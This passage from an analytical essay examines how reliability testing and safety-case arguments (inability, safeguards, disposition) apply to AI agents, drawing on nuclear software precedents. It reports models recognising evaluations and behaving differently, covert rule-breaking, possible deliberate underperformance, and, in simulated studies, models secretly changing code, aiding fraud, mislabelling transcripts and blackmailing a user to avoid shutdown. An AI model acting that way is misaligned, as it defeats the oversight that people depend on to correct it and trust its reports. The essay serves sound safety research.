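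Carlucci and colleagues didn't establish that any of these problems occurs at a real company, since they had no operating records. They dropped one candidate problem because it was unrealistic given the safeguards they had assumed, and another because it was ordinary software maintenance. FRAM is also based on the assumption that people and machines are doing their best, so it wouldn't suit an agent trying to evade its monitors.

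They used language models to suggest some of the scenarios, and warn that this can skew which ones analysts consider. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes how the makers of an AI-assisted STPA tool applied STPA to it. They found that the tool could email a report with unresolved errors, or attribute two documents to different versions of the model without alerting anyone.

### Incomplete, but by how much?

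Nobody can list every way a reactor or an agent could cause an accident. Analysts can list the harms, at least for a known deployment, but they will miss some. This happens in older industries too. Leveson and Thomas describe how an anti-theft device brought car ferries in Washington State to a standstill. A rental company had fitted its cars with the device, which disabled them if they moved while the engine was off. Parked cars on a ferry move with their engines off, so none of the rental cars could drive away at the other side.

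The ferry operator could add rental cars to its hazard list and expect the entry to stay useful for years. An agent's list needs review much more often, because its hazards can change whenever somebody changes the model, adds a tool or finds a new use for the agent.

Analysts can estimate how incomplete a list of hazards is by comparing it with another made independently. Carlucci and colleagues expect different analysts to identify different hazards from the same sources, and the overlap between their lists can be used to estimate the total, much as ecologists estimate a fish population from the overlap between two catches. Suppose one team finds 20 hazards, a second team working separately finds 15, and 12 appear on both lists. The estimated total is 20 × 15 / 12, or 25. The teams have found 23 between them, so about two are missing. If only five hazards appeared on both lists, the estimate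 would be 60, and the teams would have found half of them.

The true number is probably higher, because people with similar training tend to overlook the same things. Two teams studying the accountants' office would probably agree on most of the hazards after a few attempts. If they worked for a developer that sells to everybody, each team would first have to imagine the customers, and they might well imagine different ones.

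## What can testing show when the mix of tasks is unknown?

Testing can reveal hazards that nobody thought to list. If the accountants had their agent answer 1,000 old emails, they might catch it writing to a client's ex-husband, even if they hadn't considered how divorce could cause errors. Engineers can also use a run of successful tests to set an upper limit on the failure rate. That limit applies only to the mix of tasks they tested, and a developer that sells a general-purpose agent doesn't know what mix of tasks customers will give the agent.

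### Three divided by the number of tests

Suppose an agent fails on a fraction p of its requests, and a tester picks n requests at random from real use. Each test passes with probability 1 − p. If the tests are independent, all n pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−pn) when p is small, where e is about 2.718.

If p is 1 in 10,000 and the tester runs 30,000 requests, pn is 3, and e^(−3) is about 0.05. An agent with that failure rate would pass every test only about one time in 20, and a worse agent would do so less often. After 30,000 clean tests, the tester can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. In general, n clean tests support a limit of about 3/n at 95% confidence, or 4.6/n at 99%.

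The remaining doubt can matter a great deal. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, point out that 99% confidence in a failure probability of at most 1 in 1,000 leaves a 1% chance that the true probability is higher. The calculation doesn't show how much higher.

The simple rule also applies only if nothing fails. Littlewood and Wright calculate that claiming a failure rate of no more than 1 in 1,000 with 99% confidence takes 4,603 tests without a failure, or 6,636 tests if one fails. In practice, a regulator won't accept safety software with a known fault, so engineers have to fix the fault and test again. If the failure came on the 1,000th test, Littlewood and Wright would require another 5,635 tests without a failure. This is more than the original 4,603 because an early failure is evidence that the software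 is less reliable.

Repeating the original test until the software passes would be too lenient. Software that fails once in 1,000 demands has about a 1% chance of handling 4,603 demands without a failure, so it would eventually pass even if nobody improved it. An AI developer that adjusts a model and reruns the same safety tests has this problem too, and the adjustments may also have fitted the model to those tests.

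### Five thousand emergencies at Sizewell B

Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in Suffolk, has a computer that reads sensors in the reactor and shuts the reactor down in an emergency. The program has about 100,000 lines of code, and a much simpler hard-wired system backs it up. In 1991 a minister told MPs that inspectors wouldn't let the software operate without an acceptable safety case, according to UK Parliament's *Sizewell B*.

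The original requirement was that the computer fail at most once in 10,000 demands, a demand being any situation in which the reactor has to shut down. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, describes how experts considered how the programmers had worked, a very large automated analysis of the code, and a lot of testing, and agreed that this evidence supported a claim of only one failure in 1,000 demands. When analysts re-examined the safety case for the whole plant, they found that 1 in 1,000 was good enough.

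The experts had to rely on judgement because the tests weren't a representative sample of real demands. Engineers later ran a test that was meant to be representative. Bishop and Povyakalo (2020) report in *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand* that engineers tested the final version of the software on 5,000 simulated demands, to support the claim, at 99% confidence, that it would fail on no more than 1 in 1,000 demands.

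Accounts of this test disagree. Bishop and Povyakalo describe it as part of a programme the regulator required. Littlewood and Wright, who don't name the reactor but are almost certainly describing the same test, say the company volunteered it outside the licensing process. A passage in Littlewood's paper seems to put the number of tests at 46,000, but the other accounts give 5,000.

The engineers could calculate a limit because they had an operational profile, a description of how often each kind of demand arises in real use. EDF Energy (2024), the company that runs Sizewell B, describes statistical testing as drawing random tests from such a profile. It also lists the need for a correctness checker that detects every failure. These conditions are much easier to meet for a reactor than for an agent:

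| What the calculation assumes | Reactor protection software | General-purpose agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tests come in the same proportions as real demands | Analysts have a list of faults and estimates of how often each occurs | The proportions depend on the customers |
| The tests are independent | Operators reset the system after each shutdown | Memory may carry over, and testers may reword one request many times |
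| Testers detect every failure | The reactor should shut down every time | Many tasks have no agreed right answer |

Suppose a tester writes 300 requests and has another model reword each one 100 times. If the agent handles all versions of a request alike, the resulting 30,000 tests provide only as much evidence as 300, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. Salako and Zhao (2022) use a nuclear protection system to show how assessors can include their doubts about whether the tests are independent in the calculation. This gives more cautious limits, but assessors still have to decide how much doubt to include.

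### Failure rates too low to test

Some safety requirements are far stricter than Sizewell B's. Regulators want certain aircraft systems to fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours of flight. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of one such failure in 30 years, so the target isn't absurd. But Littlewood and Strigini showed in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) that nobody could demonstrate such a low rate by testing.

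An observer who starts with no opinion about a program and then watches it run for some time without failing should give it only even odds of running that long again without failing. Even odds of a billion hours without failure would therefore require a billion failure-free hours of testing, or about 114,000 years. A thousand copies running side by side would still need about 114 years.

Littlewood and Strigini went through the other evidence that engineers might use to fill the gap:

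- A good record helps less than people expect. If a company's last ten products all met their targets and nothing else is known, the chance that the next one will is 11 in 12.
- Two programs written by separate teams are safer than one, but they fail together more often than chance would suggest, because some inputs are difficult for everyone.
- A mathematical proof shows that a program matches its specification, which may itself be wrong.

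Combining these sources gives more confidence than any one of them, but in their view nowhere near enough.

Twenty years later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, complained that people had misread them as setting a fixed limit on what testing can show, such as 1 failure in 10,000 demands. They had meant that the limit depends on the system and on how much testing is feasible. By then, faster computers had made far more simulation possible. But as the number of tests grows, the main doubt becomes whether the simulator and the program that marks the results are correct.

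Reliability requirements had also become stricter. Littlewood and Strigini report that the protection system for the UK EPR, the reactor design now under construction at Hinkley Point C, had a target of one failure in a billion demands. Its designers proposed 5,000 tests on the real equipment and perhaps 50,000 on a simulator, according to ONR's *GDA Issue GI-UKEPR-CI-02*. Even 50,000 tests without a failure would support a claim of only about one failure in 11,000 demands at 99% confidence.

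Littlewood suggests a way to support a claim of higher reliability than anyone can test directly. Suppose a complicated protection system fails once in 10,000 demands, and there is a 1% chance that its simple backup contains any design fault. Assume pessimistically that a faulty backup always fails when it is needed. If the main system's failures are unrelated to whether the backup is faulty, the chance that both fail on a given demand is at most one in a million. But the backup must be simple enough for engineers to be nearly certain that it has no design faults, which rules out using a second language model.

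The AI safety case sketch by Buhl and colleagues had a target of less than one catastrophe in ten million years. By the rule of three, demonstrating this from operating history alone would take 30 million years without a catastrophe, so almost all the support has to come from other kinds of argument.

### When pharmacies become half the business

Even a modest claim can be wrong if the mix of tasks changes. Suppose a developer has sold its customer-service agent mostly to clothes shops. The developer tests the agent on 30,000 requests drawn from real use, 29,700 from clothes shops and 300 from pharmacies. The agent handles them all correctly, so the developer claims a failure rate of at most 1 in 10,000.

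The claim is correct for that mix, but the agent could still fail much more often than average on pharmacy requests. Suppose it never fails on clothes shop requests but fails on 1 in 100 pharmacy requests. Pharmacies make 1% of the requests, so the overall failure rate is 0.01 × 0.01, or exactly 1 in 10,000. The tests could easily have missed this, because 300 pharmacy tests without a failure only support an upper limit of 3/300, or 1 in 100, on the pharmacy failure rate.

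The agent then becomes popular with pharmacies, whose requests grow to half of all use. The failure rate becomes 0.5 × 0.01, or 1 in 200, which is fifty times the claimed limit. At 10,000 requests a day, the developer expected at most one failure a day and gets 50. The model has not changed, and every test result is still correct. The failures now delay medicines instead of jumpers, so the harm may have grown by much more than fifty times.

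*Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) gives a general rule for this. The rule divides each setting's new share of use by its share of the tests, then multiplies the original limit by the largest result. For the pharmacies, this is 50% divided by 1%, or 50. In the paper's example, engineers run 3,000 tests across five kinds of demand, with only six on the rarest kind. If that kind's share of real use rises by ten percentage points, the rule multiplies the limit by 51. An exact calculation gives about 40, so the rule is slightly conservative.

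A larger limit doesn't mean that more failures will occur. Pharmacies might be as easy as clothes shops, but the developer has no evidence that they are. If law firms start using the agent and none of the tests involved them, their share of the tests is zero and the calculation gives no limit.

Engineers would like to correct for this by measuring how demanding each setting is. Littlewood and Strigini wrote that nobody knew how to do that for software, and that the same operating system could be far more reliable at one site than at another. For an agent, engineers would have to work out how much harder a pharmacy's requests are than a clothes shop's before seeing many of them.

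### More requests than anyone can test

Even if the mix of tasks stays the same, a service that answers ten million requests a day could fail 1,000 times a day and still meet a failure limit of 1 in 10,000. Some failures are also so rare that no practical test would include one.

Ordinary software has plenty of rare faults. Littlewood cites a 1984 study of nine IBM products in which about a third of the faults would each appear only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. A customer with one computer could ignore such a fault, but if 50,000 customers ran the program all the time, it would appear about ten times a year among them.

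Jones, Tong and colleagues, in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), tried to predict rare failures in AI models. For each request, they estimated the probability of a harmful answer instead of only recording whether each answer was harmful. That probability can be one in a million even if every observed answer was fine. The highest probability in a set of requests tends to rise as the set grows, and they found that it does so fairly regularly. They fitted a line to the riskiest requests in a small test and extended it to larger sets.

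The method worked for up to about a thousand times as many requests as were tested. In experiments on dangerous chemical information, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. This is impressive for events that may never have occurred in the tests, and a developer could use the forecasts to decide whether a model needs more work before release. They are weaker evidence that a model meets a strict limit, because the true risk might be one in 100,000 when the forecast is one in a million, and about one forecast in seven was off by more than a factor of ten.

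The forecasts also assume that later requests will resemble the tested ones, so the method helps when the number of requests grows but not when the mix changes. If pharmacies grow from 1% of use to half, the line from the old requests may give the wrong forecast.

### Models that can recognise a test

In 2015, American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests. The pollution controls worked fully in the laboratory, but on the road some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The laboratory measurements were accurate but almost useless for estimating emissions on the road.

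An AI model can produce a similar gap without anyone planning it. Its training data may include descriptions of safety tests, and real tests often have giveaways, such as a fictional company or a conveniently placed file of passwords. If the model behaves differently when it recognises a test, then all the testing has been done in one setting and none in real use, as with the law firms.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues measured how well models could tell tests from real use. They asked models to estimate how likely it was that each of 1,000 prompts and transcripts, drawn from 61 datasets, came from a test. They scored each model by how often it gave a randomly chosen test a higher estimate than a randomly chosen example of real use, so guessing would score 0.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro, then one of Google's strongest models,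 scored 0.83, and people scored 0.92. Both models and people did better on transcripts of agents using tools than on ordinary chats.

This design measures whether a model can recognise a test when asked. It doesn't show whether the model would consider the question unprompted, or behave differently as a result. Anthropic's September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reports that in about 13% of transcripts from an automated safety test, the model wrote, without being asked, that it might be in a test. The true rate of recognition could be higher, since a model doesn't necessarily write down everything that affects its answer.

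In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, trained models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding a mistake. In OpenAI's o3 model, the rate of covert actions in tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But after training, the models also mentioned more often that they might be in a test. Covert actions became more common when the researchers removed this suspicion from the models' written reasoning, and rarer when they added it. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear outside the tests.

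Developers have since replaced all these models, and a rate measured on one model may not hold for its successor. Developers writing a safety case also have no simple way to correct for test recognition. The pharmacy developer could calculate the factor of 50 from the two shares, but to correct for recognition, a developer would need to know how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test, which is what the test was supposed to measure.

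Testers can make tests more realistic, for example by replaying real requests with the customers' details removed. But if the agent sends a real email or deletes a real file during a test, the test causes the harm it was meant to prevent. If the tools are fake, the model may be able to detect that.

### Testing the rare cases more

One remedy for a changing mix is to test rare kinds of demand more often than they occur. In Bishop and Povyakalo's example, the changed mix raises the limit to about 40 times its original value. Adding 300 tests of the rarest kind to the original 3,000 reduces that to 2.2 times. Adding 300 tests of each of the five kinds keeps the limit at its original value, provided no kind's share grows by more than ten percentage points.

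A developer that knows very little about the mix needs many more tests. To claim a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 for any mix of clothes shops and pharmacies, it would need 30,000 clean tests in each of the two settings. For 20 settings, it would need 600,000 in total. The claim would then hold only for mixes of those 20 settings, and a general-purpose agent will soon be used in others.

An agent's requests have no scale from mild to severe, so testers can't save effort by finding the worst case and testing only that. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software fails because of unlucky combinations of inputs, not because any one input is too extreme. An agent might refuse an expert's elaborate attempt to steal customer records but email them to someone who asks politely.

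Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that AI developers could use something like a nuclear plant's design basis, but acknowledge that it may be hard to find enough worst cases for AI. They write that the existing methods of random testing and red-teaming (hiring people to attack a model) give "very low confidence" in systems whose workings nobody understands in detail.

Red-teaming is still worth doing, because a single successful attack proves that a claim of safety is wrong. If the attacks fail, that shows only that the testers couldn't break the model in the time they had. It is similarly hard to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, since someone else may be better at drawing it out.

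### Releasing an agent in stages

A developer can also release an agent to a few customers, watch what happens, and then release it to more. The requests are real, so the developer doesn't have to guess the mix or build a convincing fake office.

Littlewood and Strigini's calculation suggests how large the steps should be. After 10,000 clean requests, an observer who began with no opinion should put the probability that the next 1,000 will also be clean at about 91%. That probability falls to 50% for the next 10,000 and about 1% for the next million. Doubling the number of customers each month is therefore much less risky than going from a trial to the whole public.

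However, early customers may not be typical. A pharmacy that volunteers for a trial may have unusually careful staff and tidy records. Criminals have little reason to join a closely watched trial when they could wait for the full release. A staged release therefore gives good evidence about common failures in ordinary use, weaker evidence about later customers, and hardly any about deliberate attacks.

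The method also works only if small failures are tolerable. If the agent sends a few jumpers to the wrong address, the developer can apologise and fix the fault. But the developer can't use a trial to find out whether the agent will help someone make a biological weapon, because the harm would already have happened by the time the developer found out.

### What records from real use can support

The best evidence about a particular pharmacy's agent is how it has performed in that pharmacy. That record reflects the pharmacy's actual mix of tasks, and it involves no separate test that the model could distinguish from real use. The pharmacy can also monitor the mix and stop relying on the old failure rate if it changes, for example if prescriptions for children suddenly double.

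But somebody has to notice the failures. Suppose customers report only one mistake in ten. If the pharmacy handles 30,000 requests and receives no complaints, it can conclude that the rate of reported mistakes is below 1 in 10,000, and so the rate of all mistakes is below 1 in 1,000. A daily check by the pharmacist would catch most wrong delivery dates, but if the agent gives bad advice in a chat, the patient may never connect it with feeling ill a week later.

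At 100 requests a day, the pharmacy would also need 300 days to collect its 30,000 requests, and the developer may change the model before then. Littlewood's cautious rule is to treat software as new after every fix and count only the failure-free operation since then, because a fix can introduce a worse fault than the one it removed. The rule seems at least as sensible for an agent, because new training can change a model's behaviour much more widely than a repair to one line of code. If the developer replaced the model every four months, the pharmacy would never collect more than about 12,000 requests on one version. Even with no failures, that would only support a claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 4,000.

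## Can one argument about a model cover every setting?

The pharmacy can use its records to measure how often its agent misdates a delivery, but not to tell whether the underlying model would help somebody attack a power grid. Few customers will ask for that kind of help, and the harm is too serious to wait for a failure and then fix it. For harms like this, developers have mostly relied on the inability argument, that a model is safe because it lacks the capability to cause the harm. This argument doesn't depend on the mix of tasks, because a model that can't find a flaw in a power station's software can't find one for any user.

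### From a harm to a test score

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, worked out how the argument would go for hacking. The steps are roughly these:

1. Name a harm. One example in the template is a person with no expertise who uses the model to find and exploit flaws in the software of critical national infrastructure.
2. Work out what capability the harm requires. The model would have to raise that person at least to the level of the next attacker up, a "cybersecurity apprentice".
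3. Choose tests that stand in for the capability. The template uses capture-the-flag exercises, in which a player breaks into a practice system and retrieves a hidden string of text.
4. Try hard to make the model succeed. Testers rewrite the prompts, add tools and train the model on worked solutions until more effort stops helping.
5. Leave a margin for better prompts and tools, and for anything the testers missed.
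6. If the model still falls short, conclude that nobody within the safety case's scope can cause the harm with it.

Suppose beginners with only a web search solve 10% of the exercises, and apprentices solve 40%. With the model's help, beginners solve 22%, which is still 18 points short of the apprentices. If better prompts and tools add 8 points a year, beginners will reach 30% in a year and the argument will still hold. If the real rate is 20 points a year, they will catch up with the apprentices in about 11 months.

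Because the steps don't refer to particular settings, such as pharmacies or law firms, the developer needs a list of harms and ways to cause them, but not a list of uses. Goemans and colleagues shorten the list of ways to cause harm by concentrating on the "easiest" attacks, those that need the least skill. If the model can't help with these, it probably can't help with harder ones. The nuclear analysts similarly use the worst pipe break, but the comparison is imperfect because a model can fail an exercise that people find easy and pass one they find hard.

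Clymer and colleagues make the claim as broad as possible by having testers assume the worst setting. The testers ask what the model could do if the developer had published the model file, or if the model were running unwatched on a powerful computer. Any ordinary customer's setting is less dangerous than these.

The argument still depends on the testers being about as inventive as the people they are worried about. Clymer and colleagues admit that this is hard to show, since testers are unlikely to find the best scaffold for any given task. Goemans and colleagues add more objections. Testers under commercial pressure may choose exercises that the model does badly on. A hostile government may have a private collection of software flaws and could use it to train the model better than the testers did. Other attack methods are state secrets, so the developer can't test for them. A model might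 also do badly on purpose. Goemans and colleagues thought this very unlikely for the models of 2024, but models have since become good at recognising tests.

They also apply the six steps only to attacks that resemble past ones. For new kinds of attack, they rely on the developer to monitor the model's use after release, revise the safety case if monitoring reveals a problem, and take the model offline in an emergency. Feakins and colleagues criticised this claim for having evidence but no argument. The safety case is also no longer a pure inability argument, because it fails if the developer can't see what users are doing or can't stop them. Goemans and colleagues point out that the harm might happen before the developer can respond, and that a developer has strong reasons not to withdraw a product that makes money.

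### One chance in ten million

The sketch by Buhl and colleagues includes an argument of this type, with a limit of one in ten million (10⁻⁷) per year for an event that kills a thousand people or more. The developer asks experts which capabilities a model would need to cause such an event, sets a red line for each, and reports tests in which the model stays below all of them.

Those tests fall far short of supporting that number. Suppose a model below every red line can do no harm, and the tests make the developer 99% confident that this model is below them all. There is still a 1% chance that it is above a line. To meet the target, the chance that such a model causes a disaster must be below 10⁻⁷ / 0.01, or one in 100,000 per year. The developer would need a second argument to show that a model above a line would almost never cause a disaster, and the inability argument was supposed to make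 that unnecessary.

Goemans and colleagues, two of whom also wrote the sketch, decided not to use a number because they thought it would suggest a level of rigour that nobody could yet achieve. Their top claim is only that the model poses no "unacceptable" cyber risk, and somebody else has to decide what is acceptable. This is more honest than giving a number, but it leaves a reviewer with little to check the evidence against.

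The sketch's expiry conditions are more practical. They depend on further training and on better prompts and scaffolds. The imaginary model took 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, and the threshold for further training is a tenth of that, or 10²⁵. A developer can count its own training operations exactly.

Improvements in prompts and scaffolds are harder to count because people other than the model's developer make many of them. Goemans and colleagues suggest watching public leaderboards for AI agents, but criminals who find better ways to use a model have no reason to post their results there.

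### When the model passes the tests

An inability argument can fail suddenly, which nuclear engineers would call a cliff edge. The margin may shrink for a year without affecting any customer, until one update eliminates it. Because the argument covered every setting, it then fails in all of them at once, and the pharmacy loses its assurance about nerve agents along with everyone else.

In 2024, Buhl and colleagues expected inability arguments to dominate early safety cases and then be replaced as models crossed the red lines. By autumn 2026, this had happened for some harms. The AI Security Institute had reported models completing its cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an attack requires a long series of steps. OpenAI had placed GPT-6 Astra at the Critical cyber level, the highest in its safety framework. Anthropic had placed Claude Opus 5.5 at its CB-1 level, which covers known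 kinds of chemical and biological weapons.

None of this proves that these models would cause a disaster. A simulated network may be easier to attack than a real one, where somebody might notice and stop the attack. But the developer still has to show that the model is safe, and can no longer use the low score as evidence.

An argument can also lose its supporting evidence before it has clearly failed. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe through automating research, because the model couldn't easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI models can do, reviewed this part of the report. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Opus 4.6 scored so high on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy that the tests could no longer show what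 the model was unable to do. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff.

These 16 people presumably know what an entry-level researcher at Anthropic does, so their opinions are worth having. But they work for the company that wants to release the model, and a survey has no equivalent of step 4, in which testers try as hard as they can to disprove the claim. Harder tests would help for a while, but each new test takes longer to build and run as models improve.

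A model may be capable enough to cause serious harm through hacking but not in other ways, so developers will probably keep using inability arguments for some harms. For the rest, they need to argue either that safeguards stop people from misusing the model's capabilities or that the model itself won't use them to cause harm.

### Arguing that the safeguards are good enough

Anthropic's original safety policy, which the company substantially rewrote in February 2026, defined levels of capability, each with its own required protections. Anthropic committed to pause if it couldn't put the next level's protections in place before reaching that level, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. When a model passes a level, the safety argument changes from "the model can't help with the harm" to "the model could help, but the safeguards stop it."

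Safeguards against misuse include training the model to refuse, classifiers (software that blocks dangerous requests and answers), and staff who close suspicious accounts. Clymer and colleagues propose that testers act as determined users, as in an inability argument, but with all the safeguards switched on. Limiting what the model can access is another way to control it, and raises separate questions.

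Invented figures show how good the safeguards would have to be:

- In a year, 2,000 people try to get help with a weapon.
- The safeguards stop all but one in 1,000 of them.
- Of those who get help, one in 100 goes on to kill a thousand people.

The expected number of disasters is 2,000 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.02 a year, or one every 50 years. That rate is 200,000 times the limit in Buhl and colleagues' sketch. To meet the limit with the other figures unchanged, the safeguards could let through only one person in 200 million, which is too low a rate to measure by testing.

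The developer could set a less strict target or find better evidence that weapons are hard to make even with help. Either would be reasonable, but with the second, much of the argument would depend on biology, chemistry and police work rather than on the model.

Safeguards can also stop working without anyone noticing. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers for chemical and biological weapons, and raised its earlier estimate of the risk from known types of weapon. In the invented example, if a gap like this let one person in 100 bypass the safeguards completely, about 11 times as many people would get help (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001, compared with 0.001), even if the classifiers still passed every test on the requests that reached them.

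A developer can make a safeguard argument without knowing what work its customers do, as long as they use the model through the developer's own service. If somebody steals the model file and runs it on another computer, the classifiers and account checks no longer apply, and the developer can no longer rely on the argument for "any realistic setting". The developer therefore has to keep the file secure for as long as the model remains dangerous.

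### A model that could but wouldn't

Safeguards against misuse don't help much if the harm comes from the model's own actions. The remaining argument is that the model could cause serious harm this way but isn't inclined to. Clymer and colleagues call this trustworthiness. Evaluators show that the model behaves well in a wide range of situations, then argue that it will keep doing so in real use.

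Testing gives only limited support for the second step, since users may together spend far more time trying to trick a model than the testers did. A model might also behave well only until it has a good opportunity to misbehave. Disposition therefore depends more on the setting than inability does. If a model can't write a working attack program, giving it more access won't change that. But good behaviour while managing a calendar is only weak evidence of how the model would behave with control of a data centre.

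Anthropic has made the disposition argument in more detail than the other developers discussed here. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) was a practice version for the models the company had deployed by summer 2025. Two Anthropic employees and METR reviewed it. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 did not pose a significant risk of "sabotage", meaning actions by the model itself that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe.

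Anthropic doesn't restrict the February claim to a single job or customer, but it excludes harms from deliberate misuse of the model. The claim also covers only catastrophes, so a pharmacy couldn't use it to show that an agent is safe with insulin.

Anthropic sets out its evidence in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) and, for a later model called Claude Mythos Preview, in Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026). It falls into roughly five groups:

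| Evidence | How it supports the claim | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Experience with earlier models | A new model probably resembles the ones before it | It might not, especially after a large gain in ability |
| What training rewards | Training should give the model little reason to develop harmful hidden goals | A badly designed exercise may reward cheating |
| Tests before release | Testers found no dangerous, consistent goals in Opus 4.6, and only limited misbehaviour in particular contexts | The model may recognise the tests or have learned to pass them |
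| Limits on covert action | A model that is bad at keeping secrets or hiding its reasoning would probably get caught | These limits may disappear as models improve |
| Monitoring and security | People or software may catch bad behaviour in time | They may miss it, or see it too late |

The fourth group is an inability argument inside the disposition argument. Testers check how well a model can keep a secret because their evidence about its intentions is incomplete, and they have a second chance to catch a model that conspires badly. But that reassurance could stop holding in the same way as the one about hacking, with no change in the model's disposition.

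Using several kinds of evidence is sensible, provided they don't all fail for the same reason. A model that could recognise tests and hide its reasoning might defeat both the third and fourth groups, and the monitors in the fifth might then miss it too.

Three days after publishing the Mythos Preview update, Anthropic clarified that its testers had attacked one key component of the system that monitors training, not the whole system. This small correction matters because a successful defence by one component is weaker evidence than one by the whole system. Similarly, testing a nuclear plant's emergency pump doesn't show that the pipes and power supply work.

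There is also contrary evidence. In summer 2026, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues described four kinds of misbehaviour by leading models acting as agents in simulated high-stakes situations. The models secretly changed code, helped users commit fraud and mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened later, and some coached whistleblowers. In earlier experiments, some models had blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down. Samuel Bowman of Anthropic worked on both the 2026 study and the pilot risk report, so the company's researchers were looking for evidence against their own argument, as Leveson would want.

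Researchers designed these situations to provoke bad behaviour, so the results don't show how often it would happen in an accountant's office. But they rule out the simplest disposition argument, which is that the leading models don't behave this way. A developer instead has to specify which settings matter and argue that the bad behaviour is rare, inconsistent or easy to catch in them.

### From "very low" to "low"

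At first, Anthropic kept its old rating of this risk but said in the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 and the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 that the risk was higher than for earlier models. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 5*, a commentary on the second system card, quotes its exact wording.

| Date | What Anthropic rated | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage by the models deployed as of summer 2025 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
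| February 2026 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low, but not negligible |
| June 2026 | Alignment risk from Claude Sonnet 5 | Very low, though higher than for previous Sonnet models |
| July 2026 | Alignment risk from Claude Opus 5 | Very low, but higher than for models released before Mythos Preview |
| August 2026 | Misalignment in high-stakes settings | Low |

The rows don't all describe the same thing, and none of the ratings comes with a number. If "very low" meant anything between one in a million and one in a thousand per year, the risk could rise several hundredfold without changing the label. "Higher than before" is useful, but a reader can't tell how much higher, or how close the risk was to the next label.

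Anthropic relied partly on comparing Opus 5 with Claude Fable 5, which it had already assessed as very low risk. Opus 5 was no more capable overall and showed no new worrying behaviour. Comparison works well in an inability argument, because if Fable 5 can't do something, a model that is weaker in every relevant way can't do it either. But a model that is no more capable overall could still be better at a few things. Lower ability also doesn't imply a better disposition, so Anthropic needed the separate finding about behaviour, which again depends on the tests.

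In August, Anthropic moved the rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings to "low". Hacking ability was the biggest reason for the changes in that report, although the company's policy has no separate rating for it. A model that is good at breaking into computers can do more damage if it misbehaves, and may evade monitoring more easily.

The second reason is that some of the evidence got weaker. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with revealing a lot that it didn't have to, including mistakes in how it had trained and monitored its models. A lack of alarms is weaker evidence if the monitor wasn't working properly for part of a training run. He also notes that the report covers the situation as of 15 July and that Anthropic didn't ask for an outside review of it, whereas METR had reviewed the pilot and part of the February report.

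Anthropic could therefore raise its estimate without finding that the models' intentions had become worse. The same small chance of bad intentions is more dangerous in a more capable model, and more worrying if developers were watching the model less closely than they thought. The company deserves some credit for changing the rating and publishing the reasons. But the people who gave the earlier rating of "very low" didn't yet know about all the mistakes, which should lower confidence in "low" as well.

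### Tested after it was built

Feakins and colleagues, at York, complain that AI developers start their safety cases with a finished model, and this complaint applies to this whole family of arguments. They note that Clymer and colleagues "specifically focus on deployment decisions", and argue that this focus separates release from the earlier choices that determine how a model behaves.

Those choices include what text to train on, how to train the model to refuse, and whether to adopt a new design that performs better but makes its reasoning harder to read. In their example, Feakins and colleagues divide the controls on each hazard into those applied during development, at deployment and after deployment. For weapons, the developer would start by removing dangerous facts from the training data. It probably couldn't remove them all from so much text, so it would add training that rewards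 refusals, then further training to deal with the requests that still got through. The developer would record the remaining risk, and a named person would have to accept it.

The criticism fits the cyber template well, because the template's steps would be much the same if the developer had been given a finished model. It fits Buhl and colleagues' 2024 paper less well, because that paper also recommends sketching the safety case while planning a training run, using it to choose safeguards and keeping records during training. The York researchers acknowledge this advice but find it brief.

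Later work from the AI Security Institute goes somewhat further. *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, by Buhl, Hilton and colleagues, describes engineers deciding whether to train a model to refuse requests for help with stealing from a bank. They consult a safety case that the developer has been revising throughout development, so it can influence how they build the model. Feakins and colleagues were only partly satisfied with the longer paper by Hilton and his co-authors. They objected to its separate "pretraining safety case" because it would split up stages that affect one another. They also thought the paper implied that a company's safety culture matters only for less capable systems, when it should matter more as systems become more dangerous.

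The York group is right about the timing, because a developer that begins its safety case after training can't use it to change that training. Its comparison with aircraft is less convincing. An aerospace engineer can usually calculate how a thicker wing spar will perform before anyone builds it, but an AI developer that adds a new kind of refusal training mostly finds out whether it worked by testing the model afterwards. Feakins and colleagues cite the OpenAI and Apollo Research training experiment as a way to reduce the risk of scheming, and the evidence that it does so comes from test results.

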